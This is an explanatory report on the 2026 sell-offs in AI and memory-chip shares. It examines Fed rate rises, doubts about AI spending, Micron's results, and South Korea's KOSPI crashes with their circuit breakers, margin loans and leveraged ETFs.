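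Expectations could lower share prices further in two other ways. Investors require a higher return on shares than on Treasuries because shares are riskier, and the prospect of several rate rises might increase the premium they require. They might also expect higher rates to slow the economy or the building of data centres, which would lower g. If g falls from 5% to 4.75% while r rises to 8.055%, the price drops by 9.2%, nearly as much as chip shares fell.

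The rise in yields by itself probably accounts for one or two percentage points of the 10% fall in chip shares, so it is misleading to blame yields themselves. Rates can explain the full fall if they also changed investors' minds about growth or risk, but nobody can observe either of those directly. An explanation that relies on them is mostly about the future of AI spending, with the rise in yields as the trigger.

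### Borrowing to build data centres

Higher rates also make data centres more expensive for companies that borrow to build them. Most of the hyperscalers' spending had come from their own profits, but they were increasingly selling bonds and considering share sales to raise more money. Mike Loukas, chief executive of TrueMark Investments, told ABC News that spending on AI was enormous and that capital "doesn't look like it's getting any cheaper in the near term."

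The direct cost of the June 5 rise was small. A company that borrowed $10 billion to build a data centre would pay an extra $5.5 million a year if its interest rate rose by 5.5 basis points, and an extra $50 million if it rose by half a percentage point. If most of the money went on equipment that lasts five years, the company would also have to write off close to $2 billion a year. Whether customers fill the data centre and how long the chips stay useful would affect its profits far more than either increase in interest.

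Large companies could still borrow in June, and lenders were not demanding much higher rates from the riskier ones. Corporate bond sales were solid, partly because of AI investment, and the extra yield companies paid over government bonds had narrowed slightly, according to the Federal Reserve. Fed officials saw no sign that AI spending was slowing, and companies kept announcing larger spending plans. Credit was tighter for many small businesses, which may be part of the reason so many smaller companies' shares fell on June 5.

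Fed chair Kevin Warsh said on October 28 that credit had tightened for some businesses and households since September, and that investors were becoming "somewhat more discerning" about where they put their money (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). He did not single out AI companies, and said high-tech investment was still leading the growth in capital spending.

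### Fed decisions from June to December

Warsh chaired his first policy meeting on June 16 and 17. President Trump, who had appointed him, wanted lower rates. The Federal Reserve (2026) voted 12 to 0 to keep its target range at 3.5% to 3.75%, as almost everyone had expected. But a surprisingly large share of officials, almost half, said they could support a rise later in the year, according to *Federal Reserve keeps rate unchanged* (Rugaber, 2026). The Fed also dropped wording that had suggested its next move would be a cut. A few officials already saw a case for a rise in June but voted to wait.

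Some economists had thought a rate rise was unlikely. Christopher Hodge, chief US economist at Natixis CIB Americas, wrote after the May jobs report that the bar for a rise was still high. He cited slow wage growth, high productivity and stable inflation expectations, and described a "goldilocks labor market" that was firm without adding to inflation, Ma reported. Hodge was right about the labour market. Average hourly pay had risen 3.4% in the year to May, half a percentage point less than in the year before, and many Fed officials agreed that jobs were not a source of inflation. But most of them also said in June that a rise would probably be needed if inflation stayed high because of AI demand, the war or tariffs.

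On July 29 the Federal Reserve (2026) held the rate again, this time by 9 votes to 3. Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan wanted to raise it by a quarter of a point. On September 16 all 12 members voted for that increase, which raised the range to between 3.75% and 4%. It was the first rise since July 2023, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026).

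Inflation had eased by then, from a Fed staff estimate of 4.1% for May to about 3.6% in August. Excluding energy and most food, it was still about 3.2%, almost the same as in April. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) for September 16, Warsh said the summer's figures did not show a meaningful improvement in the underlying trend. Unemployment was down to about 4.1%, so the Fed had little reason to worry about jobs. Officials' projections showed no cuts through 2027, according to Roytburg's *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (2026), but Warsh would not say whether more rate increases would follow.

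The Fed left the rate unchanged on October 28. Hammack dissented again, joined by Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump had tried to fire. Both wanted another rise. Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, reported that a governor and a regional Fed president had last dissented together 34 years earlier. According to Irwin (2026), in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*, energy prices had started to climb again, and officials had signalled that they might well raise rates once more before the end of the year.

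The Fed's next meeting was set for December 8 and 9. *Odds of a December Rate Hike Jump to 77%* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the odds of a rise at that meeting reached 77% after a strong jobs report on November 6. By December 4 they were about 95%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), although the government had reported that morning that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November. Brent crude cost $91.63 a barrel, barely less than on June 5.

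### Whether AI shares moved with yields

AI shares only sometimes moved in the opposite direction to yields. If interest rates were the main influence on the shares, that should have been the usual pattern. The table compares the ten-year yield with share prices in the spring and on four days when technology shares fell.

| Period | Ten-year Treasury yield | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Late April to mid-June | Up about 20 basis points | S&P 500 up almost 6%, led by technology |
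| June 5 | Up 5.5 basis points, to 4.53% | Nasdaq down 4.2% |
| June 9 | Down 2 basis points, to 4.54% | Nasdaq down about 1% |
| December 2 | Up 2 basis points, to 5.08% | Nasdaq down 0.45% |
| December 4 | Down 6 basis points, to 5.02% | Nasdaq down 2.4% |

In the spring, yields and technology shares rose together. The formula allows for this because the ratio of price to next year's payout depends only on the gap between the discount rate, r, and the growth rate, g. If good economic news raises both rates by the same amount, the ratio stays the same. The Federal Reserve attributed much of the rise in the S&P 500 to higher earnings expectations, particularly for technology companies.

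The jobs added in May were in leisure and hospitality, local government and health care, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total nonfarm payroll employment increased by 172,000 in May 2026* (2026). Restaurants and hospitals buy few AI processors, so the strong report gave investors a reason to raise the discount rate but little reason to expect faster growth in chip sales.

Similar news had much less effect later in the year. Shares slipped after the September rate rise, according to a Reuters report cited in Tiarsmith's *Everyone Seems to Have Missed the 13 Most Important Words* (2026). But Ehsan reported that the stock market barely reacted on November 6, when strong hiring again made a rate rise more likely. By then investors had already seen one rise and been told to expect another, so the news was less of a shock than in June.

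On December 4, the jobs news and the move in yields were close to the reverse of those on June 5. Economists had expected 85,000 new jobs in November, the same number LSEG had forecast for May, but the result was far worse. The two-year and ten-year yields both fell, and traders went from expecting three rate rises in 2027 to expecting two. AI shares fell even though these changes should have helped them. AMD lost 8.02%, Broadcom 7.82% and Nvidia 7.81%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Nvidia and Broadcom had fallen by similar amounts on June 5, when yields were rising.

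The bad news about AI companies on December 4 was that Nvidia would reportedly miss the deadline for its quarterly report and that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its own target. Some investors who sold shares bought government bonds for safety, so the fall in shares was one reason yields fell. The fall in yields may have helped but been too small to offset the bad news, so that day does not prove that rates are unimportant to AI shares.

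Rates look more important over the whole six months. Between June 5 and December 4, the ten-year yield rose by 49 basis points and the Nasdaq fell 5.9%. In the earlier example, raising r by that much with growth unchanged would lower share prices by 14%. Higher profits may have made up much of the difference. However, the timing only partly fits, because about a third of the Nasdaq's fall came in the last two trading days, after yields had stopped rising.

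## June 23: doubts about AI spending and chip demand

The Nasdaq closed at 26,166.60 on Monday, June 22, 1.8% higher than after the June 5 sell-off. But three of the best-known AI stocks fell sharply that Monday. Alphabet and Amazon each lost about 5%, and SpaceX, which had gone public on June 12 and wanted to put AI data centres in space, lost 16%. On Tuesday the selling moved to chip makers.

### Alphabet's lost researchers

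The departures of two prominent AI researchers triggered Alphabet's fall. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, had left for OpenAI the week before, and on Friday the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced that he was joining Anthropic, Quartz (2026) reported. US exchanges were closed that Friday for Juneteenth, so investors could not respond to Jumper's news until Monday. Alphabet lost about $264 billion of market value that day, its worst since May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals*.

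Taken literally, that is $132 billion per researcher. Investors more likely saw the departures as a sign that Google was falling behind its rivals. Morningstar's research note *Alphabet* kept its fair value estimate at $433 a share and called the drop a chance to buy. But shareholders reacted the same way when another famous engineer left later, according to *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits*.

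The departures cannot explain much else. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, which had just gained Jumper, so the news should have helped Amazon's shares if it affected them at all. A researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI or Anthropic also does not need fewer chips. If the departures of Shazeer and Jumper led investors to sell Micron on Tuesday, it was only by making them nervous about AI in general.

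### From Asia to New York

Markets fell across Asia on Tuesday, and South Korea's fell most. The KOSPI lost almost 10% and Samsung Electronics fell 12.3%, according to KTBB's *Sharp drops in Big Tech companies pull indexes mostly lower*, an Associated Press report on a Texas radio station's website. European indexes fell much less. London's FTSE 100 lost 0.09%, the CAC 40 in Paris 0.71% and Germany's DAX 0.98%, according to 中金在线's *全球市场：美股三大指数集体收跌 纳指跌超2% 闪迪、美光科技大跌逾13%* (2026), a Chinese market summary.

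Chip companies based outside the US fell more than the broad indexes. In New York trading, shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, lost more than 6%. Shares of ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines TSMC depends on, lost more than 7%.

The semiconductor index was down 7% by 9:38 a.m., eight minutes after trading opened in New York, according to *费城半导体指数重挫7%* (2026) from the Chinese business news service 第一财经. It closed down 7.87%, its largest fall since June 5, according to 每日经济新闻's *芯片股拖累纳斯达克100指数收跌3.3% 美光科技跌超13%* (2026). About nine tenths of the day's loss therefore came in the first eight minutes, and news from later in the day cannot have caused it. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, told clients that the trading halt in Seoul had set the stage for the selling in New York, and the timing supports him.

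The Nasdaq closed down 2.2% at 25,587.04 and the S&P 500 down 1.4% at 7,365.46, while the Dow lost only 0.1%. (Reports of a 3.3% fall refer to the Nasdaq-100.) More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, KTBB noted. This made the sell-off narrower than the first one on June 5, when about as many rose as fell and small companies' shares also dropped.

Many published figures for individual shares date from the afternoon and understate the final losses. Sandisk, which makes storage chips, was down 12.2% when ABC News reported on it and closed more than 13% lower. The table compares the June 23 falls with those of June 5. The figure for Marvell is from the afternoon.

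| | June 5 | June 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor index | −10.3% | −7.9% |
| Micron | −13.3% | −13.2% |
| Sandisk | – | more than −13% |
| Marvell | −16.7% | −8.1% (afternoon) |
| Intel | −11.3% | more than −6% |
| AMD | −10.9% | more than −5% |
| Nvidia | −6.2% | −4.1% |
| Broadcom | −7.9% | more than −3% |

Intel, AMD, Marvell and Broadcom all lost roughly half as much as on June 5, and Nvidia about two thirds as much. Micron lost almost exactly as much as it had then, and Sandisk, Samsung and SK Hynix all fell 12% or more, so investors seem to have had a particular reason to sell memory and storage stocks.

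Investors also sold shares outside the memory industry, so memory alone doesn't fully explain the sell-off. Applied Optoelectronics, which makes optical parts for data centres, fell nearly 14%. Its competitor Coherent and the processor designer Arm each fell more than 10%.

### Rates, returns and profit-taking

The Associated Press report carried by KTBB attributed the sell-off to worries about higher interest rates. Futures prices implied an 85% chance of a rate rise in 2026, up from 60% a week earlier. But the two-year Treasury yield fell that day from 4.24% to 4.20%, and Brent crude, at $76.80 a barrel, was 17% cheaper than on June 5. Some of the fall in yields came from frightened investors buying government bonds, so it doesn't rule out rate worries as a cause. Still, rate worries should have pulled down more than a minority of S&P 500 stocks. They probably made investors less willing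 to hold expensive shares that week without being the reason they sold on Tuesday.

The most popular explanation was doubt about whether AI spending would pay off. The four hyperscalers planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026, and ABC News described investors as having second thoughts. The order of events fits this at first sight, since two of the biggest spenders fell on Monday and their suppliers fell on Tuesday. Microsoft's rise of more than 1% on Tuesday also fits, because a hyperscaler that spends less keeps more cash, so its shares can rise on the same fear that lowers a chip maker's. Oracle, which was counting on OpenAI's money to fill its data centres, fell more than 5%.

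But Nvidia and Broadcom, which depend on the same orders, again lost the least among the large chip makers. There was also no sign on June 23 that the spending was about to stop. Alphabet had recently forecast that its investment would "significantly increase" in 2027. MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, had reportedly just raised almost $50 billion for AI infrastructure and technology.

Prices can move a long way without such a sign, as Gil Luria, head of technology research at D.A. Davidson, explained in an interview with NPR. Ruwitch (2026), in *Is AI 'one big bubble?'*, quotes Luria's view that the market swings between two stories. In one, AI makes everyone more productive and all the companies win. In the other, it is a waste of money and "this is all one big bubble." Suppose a share is worth $200 if the first story is true and $40 if the second is, and investors give the first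 a 60% chance. The share is then worth

0.6 × $200 + 0.4 × $40 = $136.

If investors lower that chance to 50%, the share is worth $120, or 12% less, even if nothing has changed at the company. This is a good explanation of why AI shares are so volatile, but it doesn't explain why the odds shifted on June 23, or why they shifted so much more for Micron than for Nvidia.

Bloomberg's *US stocks slide, as Wall Street gets AI wake-up call* (2026) attributed the selling to worries about frothy valuations after a rally of nearly three months. If "frothy" means a high price relative to earnings, the falls do not line up with it. Marvell had a P/E of nearly 100 and Sandisk one of 68, while Micron traded at about eight times forecast earnings. Micron fell as far as Sandisk and apparently further than Marvell. (Forecast and past earnings are not strictly comparable, but the gap between eight and 68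 is too wide for that to matter much.)

As on June 5, the falls correspond more closely to how far each share had risen. Even after Tuesday's losses, Micron was up 277% since New Year and Sandisk 735%, compared with 8% for Nvidia, according to ABC News. Profit-taking would produce this pattern, and Brock Weimer, an investment strategy analyst at Edward Jones, thought it was the most likely explanation because there was "no clear catalyst" for the fall. Bret Kenwell of the trading platform eToro also found the drop reasonable after such large gains.

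Profit-taking is hard to test as an explanation, though, because Micron's owners also had enormous gains to lock in on June 16 and on most other days that spring. Weimer's argument works by elimination, so it is only as good as the search for other causes. At least one other possible cause was widely known in advance. Micron was due to publish its results on Wednesday evening, and three weeks earlier Broadcom's shares had fallen 12.6% the day after it reported record revenue. Investors with large gains in Micron therefore had a new reason to sell some of their shares before the announcement. Ruwitch attributed Micron's fall mostly to nervousness about the results.

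This seems the best single explanation for the fall in memory shares, including those in Seoul, because Samsung and SK Hynix sell into the same market as Micron. It is compatible with profit-taking and explains the timing, which profit-taking alone does not. Shares in the optical companies and Arm, which had also risen fast, probably fell because their holders saw the losses in Asia and sold too. Nobody has published figures on who sold what that day, so this is a guess based on the pattern of prices.

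Ives argued that none of it reflected a change in the business. He wrote that demand for AI from companies in Asia was "showing no cracks in the armor" and that he still wanted to own the winners. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, was less sure. He called the day "a downdraft, not a crash" but told ABC News that it was fair to ask whether the return on the spending could last. Ives was mostly talking about current demand, and Sosnick about future returns. The money could still be badly spent even if demand was strong in June 2026, and in the memory business, years of strong demand can end in a glut.

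### Booms and gluts in memory chips

Memory chips built to the same standard are largely interchangeable, so their makers compete on price far more than Nvidia does. In a shortage, high prices lead every maker to start building factories, which open at around the same time, years later. Owners keep their factories running even when prices are poor, because they have already paid for the buildings and machines, and any price above the small cost of making another chip brings in some cash. The resulting glut lasts until demand catches up or the makers cut production. After the pandemic boom in computer sales faded, Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division all lost money in 2023.

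Demand from AI made the shortage unusually severe. High-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much silicon as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage, so a factory that switches to it makes much less memory for phones and computers. Prices then rise even for products unrelated to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *There isn’t just one AI bubble, strategist says*, reported in August that the price of DDR3, a nearly obsolete type of memory about 20 years old, had risen 600% in less than a year. In the week of the sell-off, the games company Valve announced a price of $1,049 for the basic version of its new console. The memory shortage had raised the price, and neither Valve nor its customers were happy with it.

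AI also changed how the chips are sold. Buyers of ordinary memory usually pay the current market price or renegotiate every month or quarter. Buyers of high-bandwidth memory have agreed on quantities and prices about a year ahead, which is how SK Hynix could sell out its 2026 production by May. These contracts protect the maker from weaker orders only until they expire, and by late June the sold-out production covered only about six more months.

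Micron's margins show how much profit it could lose if chip prices fell. In the quarter to May 2026, it spent 15.1 cents on production for each dollar of revenue, leaving a gross profit of 84.9 cents. If prices fell until the gross margin was back at 39%, its level a year earlier, and production costs per chip stayed the same, chips that had sold for a dollar would sell for about 25 cents. The gross profit on them would fall from 84.9 cents to less than 10. Unless Micron sold far more chips, an investor who had paid eight times the old profit would have paid about 70 times the new one.

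Wedbush's Matt Bryson did not expect new factories to affect the market before 2029, but investors in memory shares already had good reason to care about them. Micron traded at eight times forecast earnings, so three years of profit at that rate would equal only three eighths of its share price. The rest depended on what Micron earned after that, when a glut might arrive.

Dhaval Joshi, until recently a chief strategist at BCA Research, made this the centre of his case against chip shares in August. He thought the market had a "profit margin bubble", because prices looked reasonable relative to profits but the profits depended on margins that would "crash back to earth when demand and supply equilibrate". He uses "bubble" for any price that rises and collapses within weeks or months, whatever the buyers were thinking, so he is not claiming that people bought Micron only to resell it. His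 argument about margins depends only on competition working as it usually has in this industry, and it is unclear how many years that will take.

### Micron's results

After the close on Wednesday, June 24, Micron reported record results that beat expectations and gave an upbeat forecast, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as mega-cap tech weakness offsets chip rally* (2026). Its shares rose more than 15% on Thursday. Reversing their 13.2% fall in the sell-off required a 15.2% rise, so leaving aside Wednesday's trading, they were back to about their earlier price.

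Anyone who sold because they thought customers were already buying less memory was wrong. Ives's claim about demand held up, at least for this part of the industry. The results could not settle much about demand in 2028 or 2029. Strong orders can be misleading during a shortage, because customers who fear running out tend to buy more than they need, then order less while they use up the extra.

The chip shortage that helped Micron raised costs for other technology companies. On the same Thursday, Apple's shares fell 6.15% after it raised MacBook and iPad prices, which it blamed on more expensive components, and Microsoft's fell 3.46% after it raised the price of its Xbox consoles. If higher prices lead enough people to put off buying a laptop, that too will help end the shortage. The Nasdaq fell 0.46%, even though Micron had answered Tuesday's fears about as well as it could. Qualcomm gained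 about 3.7% after announcing that it would start selling chips and servers for data centres, which it hopes will bring in $15 billion in new revenue.

Asian markets' relief over Micron's results lasted about a day. On Friday, June 26, Japan's Nikkei fell 4.2% and the KOSPI 5.8%, and WGAU's *World shares skid as traders sell to lock in profits* (2026) again attributed the falls to profit-taking. Commentators had now used profit-taking to explain a fall just before Micron's excellent results and another just after them. It may have caused both falls, but an explanation that fits either situation doesn't rule out much.

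### US indexes from June 24 to December

The main US indexes diverged in the two days after the sell-off. AP's *US stocks end mixed, weighed down by more losses for tech giants* (2026) reported that nearly two thirds of the companies in the S&P 500 rose on June 24, but the index slipped because Microsoft lost 2.3% and other large technology companies also fell. The June 22 levels below are calculated from the June 23 closes and point changes.

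| Close on | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Dow Jones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | 26,166.60 | 7,472.79 | 51,712.71 | KTBB |
| June 23 | 25,587.04 | 7,365.46 | 51,666.84 | KTBB |
| June 24 | 25,476.64 | 7,358.22 | 51,848.90 | AP |
| June 25 | 25,358.60 | 7,357.49 | 51,920.62 | Xinhua |

From Monday's close to Thursday's, the Nasdaq lost 3.1% and the S&P 500 lost 1.5%, while the Dow gained 0.4%. Jason Vaillancourt, chief portfolio strategist at Columbia Threadneedle, wrote that AI investment was "beginning to collide with market discipline". His description fits the fall in Microsoft and Oracle better than it fits the chip makers, whose shares were about to finish their record quarter.

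By mid-August, according to Lichtenberg, Joshi was describing the boom in semiconductor shares as already "unwinding", with further to go. He saw it as one in a series of booms, after those in software shares and in silver, which data centres use as a conductor, had ended in crashes. Each time, money had moved on to something else instead of leaving the market, which Joshi thought was why no single AI sell-off had yet become a general crash. He said everything could fall together if real interest rates rose sharply, data-centre building suddenly stopped or there was a serious recession.

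By December 2 the Nasdaq was at roughly 24,700. Two days later, after the reports about OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's late accounts, it closed at about 24,190. That was nearly 11% below its June 2 record, so Sosnick's "downdraft" had not turned into a crash after more than five months. But the index was also 5.5% below its June 23 close, so investors who bought it that evening expecting the usual quick rebound still had a loss.

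## South Korea's stock market crashes and trading halts

South Korean stocks fell much further than the Nasdaq. The KOSPI closed at a record 9,114.55 on June 22 and lost 9.99% the next day. By December 4 it was at 5,241.55, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026). That is 42.5% below the record, while the Nasdaq fell about 7.6% over the same period. The Korea Exchange stopped all trading in KOSPI shares ten times between March and November because prices were falling too fast. It had done so only six times before 2026.

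### Two memory makers and a doubled index

Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix made up more than half of the KOSPI's value by early June, Kim and Park reported in the Reuters article *Chip rout puts Korea's 'ant' investors to the test*. On June 23, Samsung fell 12.31% and SK Hynix 12.47%. If the two companies made up exactly half of the index, their falls took about 6.2 percentage points off it (0.5 × 12.4%), and all the other shares must have fallen by about 7.6% on average to produce the rest of the loss. Hyundai Motor lost 12% and construction companies 9.75%. The two memory makers' weight in the index therefore explains much of its fall, but something else must have caused the losses among carmakers and builders.

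The index had also risen further than almost any other. President Lee Jae Myung took office in June 2025 promising to lift it to 5,000, according to The Korea Times' *Leveraged ETF fiasco weighs on Lee administration's economic team* (2026). It first crossed 9,000 during trading on June 18, 2026. BusinessToday's *KOSPI Plunges 8%, Trading Halted As AI Chip Sell-Off Deepens* reported that the KOSPI was still up 76% for the year at 7,404.48 in July, so it must have started 2026 at about 4,200. By its June 22 record, it had therefore risen roughly 117% in less than six months.

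Profits had risen too, and the KOSPI still traded at only about eight times forecast earnings, according to Financial News' *It's Exactly Like the Peak of the Dot-Com Bubble* (2026). As with Micron, the low multiple may only have meant that investors didn't expect the profits to last. On June 22 SK Hynix passed Samsung in market value for the first time in more than 25 years, although analysts expected Samsung to earn more. Hana Securities had warned that such a change, without a matching change in earnings, could mark the peak of a bubble, as when Cisco overtook Microsoft in 2000. By a bubble, Hana meant prices that had run ahead of profits, whether or not buyers planned to resell. June 22 was the peak, at least up to early December, but two cases are too few to show that the signal is reliable.

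### The halt of June 8

The KOSPI fell 5.54% on Friday, June 5. It opened 1.38% lower on Monday, June 8, after the sell-off in New York, and was down 8.40% by 9:03 a.m., as Jun reported in *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle* (2026). The exchange then stopped trading for the third time that year, after two halts in March during the war with Iran.

This kind of halt, called a circuit breaker, has three stages. If the KOSPI stays at least 8% below the previous day's close for one minute, all trading stops for 20 minutes. A fall of 15% stops it for another 20 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Before normal trading resumes, the exchange collects orders for 10 minutes and carries them out at a single price, according to Edaily.

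A sidecar is a milder measure. It suspends program trading, meaning computerised orders for whole baskets of shares, for five minutes once futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large companies, have been down 5% or more for a minute. It is meant to slow the spread of a fall from futures to shares. When futures become cheaper than the shares they track, programs buy the futures and sell the shares, which pushes share prices down too. Sharp rises also trigger sidecars. Of the 42 sidecars in 2026 up to July 28, 22 were for falls, according to Financial News' *'Black Tuesday' KOSPI Falls More Than 9%, Retreats to the 6,100 Level* (2026).

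On June 8, a sidecar followed at 9:34 a.m., about a minute after normal trading could resume. The index closed down 8.29%, very close to its level when trading was halted. Analysts blamed expectations of higher US interest rates and Broadcom's results, which made them fear that chip profits had peaked. The Korean won had also opened at its weakest against the dollar in 17 years. A weaker won adds to foreign shareholders' losses on Korean stocks. The won recovered after the authorities threatened to act against speculators.

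The KOSPI lost 13.4% over the two trading days. It then rose 21.8% between June 8 and its record on June 22, and crashed again the next day.

### June 23: the largest fall in points

In the second crash, on June 23, the KOSPI opened only 0.34% lower and briefly rose, according to Jun in *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%* (2026). It slid from about 9:20 a.m., a sidecar came at 11:40, and a circuit breaker stopped trading at about 2:33 p.m. The index fell further when the market reopened and closed at 8,203.84. The sidecar on the Kosdaq, the market for smaller companies, came at 11:37 a.m. that day. Korea Economic Daily's *Kospi Suffers 'Black Tuesday,' Plunges 9.99%* gives the time as 9:06 a.m., but that is the time from June 8.

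Some reports called this the biggest drop on record and others the fifth largest, depending on whether they measured it in points or percentages. The loss of 910.71 points was the largest ever, but four earlier falls were larger in percentage terms, as Bae and Lim (2026) explain in *KOSPI plunges 9.9% on foreign and institutional selling*. The largest percentage fall was 12.06% on March 4, 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Black Tuesday'*. Percentages are the better guide because a 10% fall takes the same share of an investor's holdings whether the index stands at 900 or 9,000.

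On the Korea Exchange alone, foreign investors sold a net 4.16 trillion won of shares and Korean institutions a net 4.55 trillion, while Korean individuals bought a net 8.58 trillion. Including Nextrade, a rival trading platform, foreigners sold a net 5.79 trillion won ($3.8 billion) and individuals bought 11.11 trillion, a daily record.

Foreign investors had been selling for some time, and their stake in Samsung was down to 47.52% on June 22, the lowest since August 2013. They may have sold without losing faith in memory chips, because a fund that limits how much it holds in one company or country has to sell when prices double. But when the sellers are large funds and most of the buyers are individuals hoping for a quick rebound, prices depend on how long those individuals are able and willing to keep buying.

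Besides weak US technology shares and doubts about AI profits, Bae and Lim list a local cause: MSCI, whose indexes many international funds copy, left South Korea off its watchlist for a possible upgrade from emerging to developed market. This may have disappointed investors who had bought Korean shares in the hope of an upgrade, and it would affect large companies of every kind, including Hyundai.

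MSCI's decision was probably a minor cause. It left South Korea's classification unchanged, so no fund that copies an index had to sell. The won weakened by only 2.1 won to 1,539.1 per dollar, which does not suggest that investors were pulling their money out of the country, and foreigners were net buyers on the Kosdaq. Memory shares in New York, which the decision did not affect, fell as far as Samsung and SK Hynix did. Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, ruled out wider economic causes because oil, US bond yields and the dollar had barely moved. Han thought investors were taking profits after crowding into chip shares.

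Shares in companies that don't make chips may have fallen because investors sold the index as a whole. A fund that wants to own less of South Korea can sell KOSPI 200 futures or a basket of shares, which lowers Hyundai's share price along with Samsung's. Futures had fallen sharply enough to trigger the sidecar at 11:40, well before the halt, but nobody has shown how much of the selling was index selling.

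### How borrowed money deepens a fall

Many of the individuals had borrowed to invest. Kim and Park described a Seoul resident, Laura Byun, who used a bank overdraft of about 15 million won ($9,700) to buy a fund that doubles Samsung's daily return. Byun's 20% gain had become a 17% loss by the morning of June 8. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, put individuals' borrowing and similar bets on shares at more than 60 trillion won at the end of May. More than half of that was margin loans, which are loans from brokers secured on shares. Margin loans had grown from 27.3 trillion won at the end of 2025 to 37.8 trillion on June 17, according to Bloomingbit.

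A margin loan can turn a falling price into a forced sale. Suppose an investor puts up 40 million won, borrows 60 million and buys 100 million won of SK Hynix shares. Suppose also that the broker requires the shares to stay worth at least 140% of the loan, or 84 million won. If they fall 18%, to 82 million, the investor is 2 million won short and must add cash or let the broker sell. Each sale repays part of the loan but also shrinks the holding, so the broker has to sell 5 million won of shares to restore the ratio:

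(82 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 77/55 = 140%.

The sales push the price down a little further. That takes other investors below their own limits, and their brokers sell too.

In this example, a single fall of 12.47%, like SK Hynix's on June 23, would not trigger a forced sale, but two bad days in a row might. This is consistent with what happened after the back-to-back falls of June 5 and 8, when forced sales exceeded 10% of the amount investors owed on unsettled purchases, for the first time since October 2023, according to *Forced stock liquidations top 10% for first time this year* (Kim, 2026).

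Leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs), like the one Byun bought, sell for a different reason. They trade like ordinary shares and promise twice the daily return of Samsung or SK Hynix. AMRO, a research office that monitors East Asian economies, explains how they work. A fund with $100 of investors' money holds $200 of exposure to the stock, partly through contracts with banks. If the stock falls 1%, the fund loses $2 and has $98 left. It should now have $196 of exposure but has $198, so it sells $2. In general, after a price change of r, a fund with assets A that doubles the return must trade

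2A(1 + 2r) − 2A(1 + r) = 2Ar.

After a 12.4% fall, the fund has to sell shares or contracts worth almost a quarter of its value that morning. It has to buy after a rise, so these funds can also speed up a rally.

The first 14 such funds in South Korea began trading on May 27, less than four weeks before the peak, along with two that bet against the same stocks. On some days they accounted for around 40% of all KOSPI trading, but AMRO put their combined assets at less than 1% of the two companies' market value. At June 22 share prices, that is less than about 41 trillion won, so their required selling on June 23 was at most about 10 trillion won. Institutions as a group sold a net 5.5 trillion won, so unless other institutions were buying heavily, the funds' selling was probably well below that limit, though it could still have been large enough to affect the market.

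The timing suggests a smaller role. The funds adjust their holdings near the close, and on June 23 the KOSPI was already down 8% at 2:33 p.m. Their own trades could therefore explain little more than the last two percentage points, though other traders may have sold earlier because they knew what was coming. On June 8 the index did not slide at the end of the day at all. And the largest crash of the year, on March 4, came almost three months before the funds existed. (Older leveraged funds, which follow the whole index, may have made that one worse, according to *Leveraged ETFs may have fuelled Kospi plunge*, an article on Risk.net. It attributed much of the fall to South Korea's dependence on Middle Eastern oil.)

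South Korean officials disagreed about how dangerous the borrowing was. The Financial Supervisory Service, which oversees brokers, had described margin loans as manageable at 0.58% of the market's value, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Warns "Samsung Electronics 2x Leveraged ETF Will Intensify Investor Concentration"*. But *Lee Chan-jin Regrets Approving Single-Stock Leverage ETFs* (Lee, 2026) reported that on June 22 the agency's governor, Lee Chan-jin, called low ratios of this kind a "statistical illusion". His point is sound, because the ratio falls when share prices rise, even if the debt stays the same, and would double if prices halved.

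### Four halts in July

The KOSPI gained 3.3% on June 24 and another 5.4% on June 25, around the time of Micron's results. On June 26 it fell far enough to trigger the year's fifth circuit breaker at 12:10 p.m., but closed down only 5.81%.

On July 7 Samsung forecast that its second-quarter operating profit would be 19 times that of a year earlier. Its shares fell, and the KOSPI was down 8.03% when trading stopped at 1:51 p.m., according to CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers* (2026). Samsung was down 9.75% and SK Hynix 10.58% around that time. Analysts told BusinessToday that investors had already expected the profit and doubted that it could last. Some shares fell for reasons unrelated to chips, including Hanwha Ocean, which lost 24.29% because Canada had chosen German submarines over Korean ones. The index recovered some of its loss to close down nearly 5%,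 according to 每日经济新闻's *韩国综指收跌5%* (2026).

The next halt came on July 13, when the KOSPI fell 8.95% to 6,806.93 (Kwon, *KOSPI Breaks Below 7,000… Seven Circuit Breakers Triggered This Year Alone*, 2026) after the United States and Iran exchanged new strikes. This halt is usually described as having little to do with AI.

The worst two days were July 28 and 29. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory maker, had just made a strong debut on the Shanghai stock market, and investors worried that it would compete with the Korean companies and end the shortage sooner. On July 28 the KOSPI lost 10.84%, SK Hynix 14.65% and Samsung 13.39%, according to The Korea Times' *'Black Tuesday'* (2026). The KOSPI's percentage fall was larger than on June 23, but it came to only about 732 points because the index was already much lower.

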